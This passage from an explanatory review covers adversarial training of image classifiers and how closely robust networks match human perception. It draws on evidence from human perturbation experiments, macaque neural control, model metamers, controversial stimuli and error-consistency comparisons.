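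The earlier example with two measurements of cats and dogs shows why training against perturbations should remove fragile features. In that example, x₁ averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while x₂ averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2. The attacker can lower the cats' average x₁ only to 0.8, which still indicates a cat, but can lower their average x₂ to −0.1, the same as for unaltered dogs. Giving x₂ any weight therefore makes the worst case worse, so the best robust classifier ignores it.

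| Score | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + 40x₂ (ordinary training) | 99% | 8% |
| x₁ (adversarial training) | 84% | 79% |

The robust classifier loses 15 points of ordinary accuracy because it stops using x₂, which was useful. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a trade-off is inherent and doesn't just result from poor training. But whether a feature counts as fragile depends on ε. If ε were only 0.05, x₂ would still average 0.05 for cats after an attack, and the classifier would keep using it.

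### What robustness costs, and how much there is

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models with that of ordinary models. On ImageNet, 30 adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the average gap was 14.0 points when the designs matched exactly. The ImageNet comparison used the ordinary models' original training recipes, even where better ones now exist, so it may understate the gap.

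People seem to classify the same photographs both accurately and stably. If they really are as stable as they seem, photographs must contain enough robust information for high accuracy, and current networks lose accuracy because they fail to extract it. The two-measurement example has no such unused information, so it can't show whether the loss is inevitable for vision.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. An early edition also lists the model by Madry and colleagues, a reference point for progress since 2018.

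| Model | Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked model in the RobustBench package | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Highest-ranked model in VanillaBench | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 record is slightly uncertain because Bunzel gives 75.28% for a model that the package lists at 73.10%. On ImageNet, the leading model is a modified Swin-L, a type of transformer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report nearly the same result for a Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images, 79.7% and 62.3%. As of July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024.

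Perturbations of ε = 4/255, about 1.6% of the brightness range, still make the best ImageNet model lose about a fifth of its correct answers. Attackers can therefore fool even the most robust networks with images like the ostrich pictures, but they can no longer make such images from almost any photograph.

### Gradients and recovered images

The gradient of a network's loss with respect to an image has one value for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture of what the network is most sensitive to. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary network's gradients look like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained networks follow outlines and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call the latter *perceptually aligned gradients*. The two-measurement example suggests why they appear. The gradient of the ordinary score is (1, 40), which is almost entirely the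 fragile measurement, while the gradient of the robust score is (1, 0), which excludes that measurement.

In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues examined representations instead of gradients. They started from noise or an unrelated picture and adjusted it until its representation in a late layer matched that of a target photograph. The result looked like the target when they used a robust network, but with an ordinary network it still looked much like the starting picture, as Sabour and colleagues' altered cars had. Images with similar representations are therefore more likely to look similar to people when the network is robust.

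Both results rely largely on how the pictures look to researchers. Gaziv and colleagues say only that attacks on robust networks "introspectively seem to engage human perception". Even when a gradient follows a dog's outline, the network may weight the parts of that outline differently than a person would.

### Changing what people report seeing

Robust networks still change their answers when a perturbation is larger than those they trained on. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether these larger perturbations also change people's answers, as they should if the networks use features like ours.

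The team compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones, with ε set to 1.0, 3.0 or 10.0. They used each network to generate two kinds of change to animal photographs. One kind only had to make the network misclassify the photograph, while the other had to make it choose a particular wrong category. Online, 119 people viewed the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise pattern afterwards, and then had unlimited time to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

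The main comparison used changes of size up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the team estimated that random noise of size 30 does not impair people's recognition. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about 8% of the brightness range, which is enough to see.

| Source of the change (size 30) | People abandoned the original category | People chose the intended category |
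| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Very weak effect | Less than 10% |
| ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3.0 | About 90% | About 60% |
| ResNet-50 trained with ε = 10.0 | Less often than with ε = 3.0 | About 60% |
| Blending in a photograph of the intended category | – | No effect |

The 90% rate of missing the original category could be misleading on its own, because someone clicking at random would miss it 89% of the time. The 60% rate of choosing the intended category is better evidence, because random clicking would hit it only 11% of the time. Blending in a real photograph of the intended animal had no effect within the same limit, so the robust network must have been much better at identifying which pixels to change.

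Earlier experiments used changes of similar or greater size with far less effect. Elsayed and colleagues used changes of size 48.7, which added only a few percentage points of errors, even though people saw the pictures more briefly and with noise afterwards. The difference is probably due mainly to the networks used to design the changes, since Gaziv and colleagues also found almost no effect when they used an ordinary network.

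The result held for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds and didn't depend much on the starting picture. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when the team started from pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from random noise, although some categories made from noise rarely looked convincing. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues had also started from noise, but the ordinary networks they used assigned the intended category to images that still looked like static.

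An attack on an ordinary network mostly changes n in the earlier score s + n, and people hardly notice that change. An attack on a robust network has to change s, which people also use, so they respond to it too. That response is the best behavioral evidence that adversarial training moves a network toward features that people use.

Gaziv and colleagues describe these nearby changes as "wormholes" between categories and suggest that human vision has "bugs" like those of networks. The comparison to bugs seems doubtful. When a network calls a chair an ostrich, we count it as wrong because people still see a chair. If people call an altered dog a cat, no similar standard makes them wrong, since the picture may now show enough of a cat to deserve the label. The result also does not refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, because the conjecture's 1% limit allows changes of size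 3.9 at most.

The match with people is also incomplete. For people to abandon the original category as often as a second robust network did, the changes had to be about twice as large. All the networks were ResNet-50s, but those trained under a max-norm limit were significantly worse at steering people toward a chosen category. The RobustBench table lists robust accuracies for max-norm attacks, so a high rank there need not mean a close match with people.

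### Controlling neurons in visual cortex

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a robust ResNet-50 to control activity in the IT cortex of three macaques. They tried to raise activity in a chosen combination of recording sites without affecting other combinations, whereas Guo and colleagues had tried to change activity at one site at a time.

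On the first day, the team recorded from about ten sites while a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted the network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions. They measured the effects in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, so a range of 4σ covers most of those responses.

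On average, activity rose by 2.7σ in the intended direction, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. In one single-site experiment, a site that fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones. Yet the researchers could barely see the changes to the photographs. This resembles the paradox Guo and colleagues described, and it means that being able to control IT neurons doesn't imply being able to control what an animal or a person sees.

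Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted robust and ordinary ResNet-50s to sites in the face-selective parts of IT cortex in two macaques. Both kinds of network predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to make series of 11 pictures intended to raise or lower a site's activity in regular steps, and measured how well the actual responses followed those steps.

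| Correlation between intended and actual activity | Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First monkey, five sites | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey, five sites | 0.711 | 0.308 |

These correlations show that the robust network gave more precise control over firing, not necessarily stronger firing. Its pictures seemed to emphasize the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's emphasized textures such as hair and fur. When the team made pictures for which one network predicted high activity and the other low, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

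The advantage doesn't seem limited to one design or brain area. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes similar tests of ten networks on five macaques, with recordings from the visual areas V3 and V4 as well as IT. Adversarially trained ResNets and transformers consistently changed activity as intended. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 preprint by Prince and colleagues also reports stronger neural control with robust networks.

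Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation of how a network can predict neurons' responses well but be poor at designing images to control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to property a, which varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 1. A fitted model predicts a + 5b, where b is a fine detail with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Because b hardly varies, the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.99. But the quickest way to raise the model's prediction is to change b five times as much as a, and the neuron ignores b. The mistake therefore shows up in images designed using the model but not in ordinary photographs. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary likewise depends on directions in which the training images barely vary.

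### Whether natural videos become straighter

Another test uses videos instead of altered photographs. Each frame has a representation, so a video traces a path through the space of representations. In 2019 Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found that these paths are straighter in human perception than in the raw pixels, and the straightness may make it easier to predict what comes next.

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, the change from the previous frame is vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. They measured curvature at each frame as the angle between vₜ and vₜ₊₁, then averaged it over the video. If every angle is zero, the path is straight.

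Ordinary networks trained to recognize objects generally made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Every adversarially trained network had straighter paths than its ordinary counterpart, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Networks built to resist noise and other common distortions did not show this effect. The effect also did not extend to networks that label every pixel or predict the next frame, tasks for which straight paths aren't helpful.

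Straightness is a real similarity to human vision, but weak evidence of shared features. A network trained to respond smoothly to small changes might well respond smoothly from one video frame to the next, whatever features it uses. A system can also produce a straight path without recognizing anything. If a scene slowly gets darker, for example, the output of a system that measures only average brightness follows a perfectly straight path.

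### Far from the training images

The min-max objective covers only images within ε of a training photograph. If all photographs of cats lay at one point and all photographs of dogs at another, 130 away, a network trained with ε = 3 could meet the objective perfectly by switching from "cat" to "dog" at any distance between 3 and 127 from the cats. Where it switches within that range depends on the network's design and on how training went. People may switch at a different place, and nothing in the training would correct the network.

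The training objective also doesn't cover other kinds of changes. In one demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the distortions in that test set, but fog changes many pixels greatly, so resistance to small changes doesn't protect against it.

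A larger ε would cover more of the space between photographs, but it can train a network to ignore changes that people care about. If a change within the limit makes people see a dog instead of a cat, the network is still trained to answer "cat".

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo show that training a network against perturbations of size 3 can affect how it responds to perturbations of size 30, in a way that partly matches people. But Reznik and colleagues point out that images designed using a network can influence people even if the network only partly corresponds to human vision and draws the boundaries between categories in different places. In their own tests, robust classifiers still categorized some images very differently from people.

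## Images built to make networks and people disagree

Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training photographs. To compare networks and people on other images, researchers synthesize them, usually by changing random noise until a network responds in a chosen way. A *model metamer* produces nearly the same activity in a network layer as a given photograph. A *controversial stimulus* makes two networks confidently give different answers. Researchers then ask people what both kinds of image show. Other researchers have tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class.

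### Matching a layer and asking people what they see

The word "metamer" comes from the study of color. Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because each of the eye's three types of color sensor responds the same way to both. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) note in *MAME* that such matches revealed that people don't sense wavelength directly.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for similar matches in networks:

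1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity a in one layer.
2. Start with an image of random noise and record its activity a′ in the same layer.
3. Adjust the pixels to reduce ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, keeping the network's weights fixed.
4. Repeat until a′ is almost equal to a.

If a metamer matches the photograph at one layer, it also matches at every later layer, because those layers are computed from that one. The network therefore gives both images the same label, though their activity in earlier layers can differ. The team kept a metamer only if it got the same label as the photograph and produced activity far closer to the photograph's than two random photographs produce to each other's.

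If a layer records every property that people use to name an object, a metamer for that layer has all those properties, and people should be able to name it. If they can't, the layer has lost something people use. In the earlier example, where a network scores "chair" as s + n, an adversarial example shows only that the network responds to n, which people hardly notice. A metamer in which nobody sees a chair shows that s can disappear without changing the layer's activity. The network may still use s, but if so, the layer no longer keeps it separate from n.

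Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each metamer rather than tell the metamer apart from the photograph, because people can notice differences that don't matter for recognizing an object. Failing this test can count against a network, but passing it is little evidence in the network's favor. A system that copied every pixel would pass, since its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, but it wouldn't recognize anything.

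### How recognition falls with depth

About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image followed by a noise pattern, then clicked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The team tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger image collections.

Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People were worse at recognizing metamers from later layers, and they were near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognized these metamers as accurately as they recognized the photographs. People's answers for the late layers had no detectable pattern, so there was no sign that the metamers consistently reminded them of something else.

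Feather and colleagues then tested whether changing the networks would help.

| Change to the network | People's recognition of its metamers |
| --- | --- |
| Training without category labels | Still approaches chance in the last layers |
| Training on stylized images, which reduces texture bias | No improvement |
| Training on random perturbations | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but still worse than for photographs |
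| Smoothing before the network reduces resolution | Much better in middle layers, little change in the last ones |

The result for stylized images is further evidence that a higher shape bias needn't mean more human-like features. The decline with depth also occurs in networks trained to recognize speech. Their late-layer metamers sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word.

Every version of adversarial training that the team tried made metamers more recognizable, but across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with recognizability (correlation 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognized the metamers of one much better. Robustness tests whether a network keeps its answer when an image changes in ways that don't alter a person's answer, whereas metamers test whether people still recognize a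 changed image that produces the same activity in the network. Recognizability was also not significantly related to how well the networks predicted activity in the visual cortex.

Many different images can match the same activity, so the result also depends on which of them the search finds. When Feather and colleagues made the search favor smooth images, people recognized more of an ordinary AlexNet's metamers, though fewer than those of an adversarially trained one. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes an addition to the search with the opposite effect, which makes any network appear to share very little with people. It recommends comparing networks without such additions, and Feather and colleagues did so in their main experiments. Even then, the search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Finding an unrecognizable metamer proves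 that the network tolerates a change that people don't, but failing to find one doesn't rule out such a change.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 of the networks' layers, people and other networks largely recognized the same metamers. The team concluded that many of a network's invariances are idiosyncratic, shared by neither people nor other networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

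If the idiosyncratic invariances are the problem, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognize, because it can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made such images by switching between networks every few steps of the search. Metamers made with four convolutional networks were recognizable even at late layers, while those from a single network were not. The method failed with four ordinary transformers, so what networks share isn't always human-like. Lukas and colleagues tested the images with other networks and automatic measures of image quality instead of human participants. This is a reasonable substitute, at least for convolutional networks, because Feather and colleagues found a close match between human and network recognition.

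Networks can have different invariances and still be equally accurate on ordinary photographs. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. A second network might instead detect carpets and sofas. Both could be as accurate as a person and agree on almost every photograph. But the first would also label a phone picture of a bare wall "pet", and the second would do the same for a professional photograph of an empty living room. Neither would give that label to the other's picture, and a person would see no pet in either.

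If two networks both used exactly the features that people use, each would recognize the other's metamers. If either fails to, at most one of them uses human features, and if people can't recognize either network's metamers, neither does. The properties that different systems rely on usually occur together in photographs, so the systems agree, but metamers can separate these properties.

People may also have idiosyncratic invariances. Feather and colleagues can't search a brain for them, but argue that a recognition system doesn't need them, because changes to networks' training and design reduced them. This shows that such invariances are avoidable, but people could still have them.

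Kamao and colleagues have begun to search for human metamers directly. Their program changed a photograph along directions taken from a robust ResNet-50. Participants saw the original and the changed version, then one of the two again, and said which it was. Their answers set the size of the next change. Participants were less sensitive to changes in low-level feature statistics than in high-level ones, and the team concluded that the network's early processing is less like ours than its late processing.

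That is compatible with the finding that early-layer metamers are easy to recognize, because an early layer can keep everything people need to recognize an image and also register details they can't see. Only the newer test can detect this extra sensitivity. The directions it tests still come from the network, though, so it can't find human invariances in other directions.

### Pitting networks against each other

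Golan and colleagues compared networks as models of human vision using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make the networks disagree. Accurate networks nearly always agree on ordinary test images, so people's answers to those images can't show which network is closer to human vision. If network A classifies a controversial image as a 3 and network B classifies it as a 7, at least one must differ from people's answer. Researchers also don't have to assume, as they do with adversarial examples, that a small change to an image leaves the correct answer the same.

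To measure how strongly two networks disagree about an image x, the team used the score

c(x) = min { p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

where p_A(3) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 3. The score is the smallest of the four terms, so it is high only if A is confident of a 3 and rules out a 7, while B does the reverse. Golan and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels to raise the score, accepting images above 0.75.

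Their first experiment compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When an image was built to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, people usually saw no digit in it, which counts against both models. One classifier had also been trained on images without digits, but it still confidently found digits in such images.

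The model that best predicted people's ratings had a separate model of what each digit looks like, and chose the digit whose model gave the image the highest probability. When the team built images that this model and an ordinary classifier labelled as different digits, people almost always saw the digit this model chose. At least for digits, this supports the 2014 suggestion by Nguyen and colleagues that such models might be harder to fool.

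The second experiment used 60 people and seven models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A model trained both to label images and to estimate how probable they are predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, its lead over those two was not significant. In both experiments, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

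The ranking also changed with the type of image. For ordinary digits, the models that learned what each digit looks like predicted people's ratings worse than the standard classifiers did. For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a standard network first trained on ImageNet. Golan and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary and controversial images test different aspects of how closely a model resembles people.

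### Robust networks that disagree on ImageNet

When Golan and colleagues built images that two robust networks classified differently, people often couldn't recognize anything in them. This makes it hard to compare where networks and people draw the boundary between two classes, as with the fooling images of 2014. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN could produce. BigGAN is an image generator trained on ImageNet to turn a list of random numbers and a choice of classes into a picture.

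The team tested four adversarially trained networks. Two were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). For each image they picked two networks, f and g, and two classes, A and B, and looked for the generator input u that solves

minimize −log f(A | x(u)) − log g(B | x(u))

where x(u) is the picture BigGAN draws from u, and f(A | x(u)) is the probability that the first network gives class A. If both networks give their assigned class a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If both prefer A, so that f gives A 0.99 and g gives B only 0.005, the total is 5.3.

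The input u has 130 numbers. Two set the mixture of the classes, and the rest determine other aspects of the picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 inputs, scored the pictures using only the networks' output probabilities, and moved toward the inputs that did best.

Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. They kept three images for each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so ten people saw each one. With no time limit, they chose between the two classes the networks had assigned to the image and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

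| Networks and images | Network's agreement with a person | Other people's majority view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four networks, on images designed to divide them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, counting only answers rated "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| The same four, on images designed to divide other networks | 64.6–72.0% | Significantly higher than the networks |
| 17 further robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

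The images often look unnatural, but people largely agreed on what they showed. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks matched that answer only 45% to 55% of the time.

In the first result, the four networks' rates of agreement with people had to average 50%, because the two targeted networks always give opposite answers and each human answer matches exactly one of them. The individual rates could still have differed. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, with as much random variation as real people show. That network then agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, so none of the four came close to capturing real people's judgments. But four fairly human-like networks with different weaknesses would also score about 50% each, so the figure by itself doesn't measure how much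 the networks differ from people.

The 17 further networks provide a better measure because the team didn't use them to make or select the images. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and agreement between people scores 100%, the networks score about 55%. They agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often.

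This comparison still favors people somewhat, because the team chose the images to make robust networks disagree, not people. People would presumably agree less on images designed to make them disagree with one another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) moves toward such images, using digits from near the boundaries between a network's classes that individuals judge differently. Reznik and colleagues accept that they could not target individual people, but conclude that the 17 networks would be very unusual members of the human population.

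They list other limits. All the networks had trained against max-norm perturbations of 4/255, and other types of robustness may give different results, as they did for Gaziv and colleagues. The networks also differed in their training data and procedures, and there was only one trained copy of each, so the team can't tell whether a difference comes from the design or from one training run. Participants couldn't answer "neither", and eight classes are a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000.

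### How much of image space a class occupies

Metamers and controversial stimuli are individual examples, so they don't show how common such images are. Salvatore and colleagues tried to describe all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class c:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }, with every pixel value between 0 and 1

They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold". They draw samples from it with the search from random noise described earlier, and estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using the *participation ratio*:

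d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along them is uncorrelated. If three directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, d is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, d is about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

Their second estimate of dimension compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In one dimension, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time, but in ten dimensions this happens only about once in 1,000 cases. The method underestimates the dimension unless there are enormously many samples, so the team treats its result for networks as a minimum.

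| CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 dimensions in all | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network's set | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks' sets | About 250 | About 150 |

The team also tested CLIP, requiring an image to match a caption about twice as well as real photographs do. The samples still had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions. A caption of random letters gave about the same number, so the high dimension depends little on the caption's meaning.

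To explain why this should make networks easy to fool, Salvatore and colleagues work out how far a random image is from a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max { 0, √(d/6) − R }²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the squared difference between a random point and the ellipsoid's center averages 1/6. The second term covers the remaining distance in the other directions if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. In the paper's simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

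The formula explains the trend better than it explains the size of actual adversarial changes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, far less than 50. Real networks are easier to fool than the ellipsoid suggests. The team found that the distance from a random image to the set approached zero for the highest-dimensional sets.

The fixed threshold of 90% confidence may be another reason, besides the start from noise, why the more robust of the team's 18 CIFAR-10 networks had lower-dimensional sets. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore includes many typical photographs for an ordinary network but only images that produce unusually high confidence for a robust one. This could make a robust network's set look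 smaller than it would at a threshold suited to its usual confidence.

The images also change with robustness. Samples from an ordinary network look like noise, and those from a network with 43% robust accuracy are still unrecognizable, with participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. A network with 71% robust accuracy produces recognizable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with its lowest participation ratios (140, 133 and 80, respectively). On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks begin to show textures and parts of objects.

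A network's samples can come closer to photographs in their number of dimensions, but even the most robust networks' samples vary mostly in different directions from photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the two sets and found them only slightly better aligned than random directions would be.

### Whether photographs stand for everything people accept

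Salvatore and colleagues compare every image a network accepts with only photographs for people. But people also recognize cats in drawings, silhouettes, noisy pictures and pictures with the wrong texture. The BigGAN images are direct evidence of this, because people consistently classified many that look unlike any photograph.

The set of images people call "cat" has no single participation ratio, because the ratio depends on which images are collected. A million copies of one cat photograph, each with a different pattern of barely visible noise, would vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions and have a participation ratio close to 3,072. A collection of many different cat photographs might have a ratio of 10, and adding noise with a tenth of their total variance would raise it only to about 12. People would call every image in both collections a cat. A comparison of 3,060 with 10 therefore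 depends heavily on how the researchers collected the images.

The distance formula allows a fairer comparison. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range, the noisy copies fill a ball with a radius of about 1.1. With d = 3,072 and R = 1.1, the average squared distance from a random image to this ball is about 460, nearly as large as for a low-dimensional set. A set that extends only a short way in every direction can therefore be far from most images. A network is easy to fool because its sets reach close to almost any starting image.

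The corresponding measurement for people is how much an image has to change before they confidently see a cat in it. The nearest evidence is from Gaziv and colleagues, who could often lead people to choose an intended category by changing an image much less than two photographs typically differ. The images people will assign to a category therefore extend well beyond photographs of it, but they don't appear to include the static that an ordinary network confidently calls a cat.

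## Larger models and models trained on human judgments

Most networks in these comparisons learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled photographs. Newer ones have learned from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, from captions instead of category labels, or from people's judgments about which pictures are alike. Any of these changes could bring a network's features closer to ours. One way to check is to show people and networks the same difficult pictures and compare their mistakes.

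### Measuring whether two systems miss the same pictures

Two systems that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never miss the same one. To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on a share

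e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the pictures. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. If they actually agree on a share o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

A κ of 0 means the two agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are always right or wrong together.

If a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 80, then e is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and κ depends on how many mistakes they share.

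| Pictures both miss | Pictures both get right | Agreement (o) | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 6 | 76 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the network misses every picture the person misses, but κ is only 0.62 because the network also misses ten others. The highest possible κ therefore depends on how close the two accuracies are.

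In the 2014 ImageNet comparison, GoogLeNet made 102 mistakes and the trained annotator made 76, with 30 in common. The same formula gives them a κ of about 0.30. Some of that agreement came from images with wrong labels, on which both were marked wrong. The measure also ignores what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a blurred cat a dog and a network that calls it an oven count as agreeing.

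People and networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of ten people and sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with one another. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no closer to people. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that some researchers considered the best model of the primate visual pathway, made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50.

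### What larger training sets changed

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, noisy pictures and pictures with low contrast. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. By then, the best models were at least as accurate as people on most kinds of picture. The size of the training set mattered most. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people overall.

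More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and conflicting images). On the other twelve, where models were often more accurate than people, κ stayed low regardless of a model's accuracy. Noisy Student also had a low κ, which suggests that a large training set isn't enough to make a model's errors human-like.

CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, came closer to people. To find out why, the team tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures that CLIP had relabeled. It coped no better with altered pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, so better labels did not explain CLIP's advantage. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did very poorly, so learning from captions was not enough on its own. The advantage seems to come from combining captions with a transformer.

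Networks resembled one another mostly because of what they had learned from. The table gives the κ of two networks with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Conflicting images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, a different design with the same training photographs | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
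| ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training pictures altered the errors far more than changing the network's design did, except on silhouettes. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn whatever predicts the label in their data.

Models then grew much larger. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for its model, ViT-22B, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier networks. Scale had almost closed the gap in shape bias, but the κ between the same version of ViT-22B and people was only 0.26, compared with a typical 0.43 between two people.

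In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a ResNet on altered images increased its shape bias but made its errors less like people's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) studied systems that combine vision and language, and found no apparent relation between the size of the language model and shape bias. GPT-4V, then one of the most capable such systems, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study.

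In 2023 Wichmann and Geirhos judged deep networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognize objects at a glance. They treated agreeing with people on individual images as a much stricter test than matching their overall accuracy.

### Text-to-image models as classifiers

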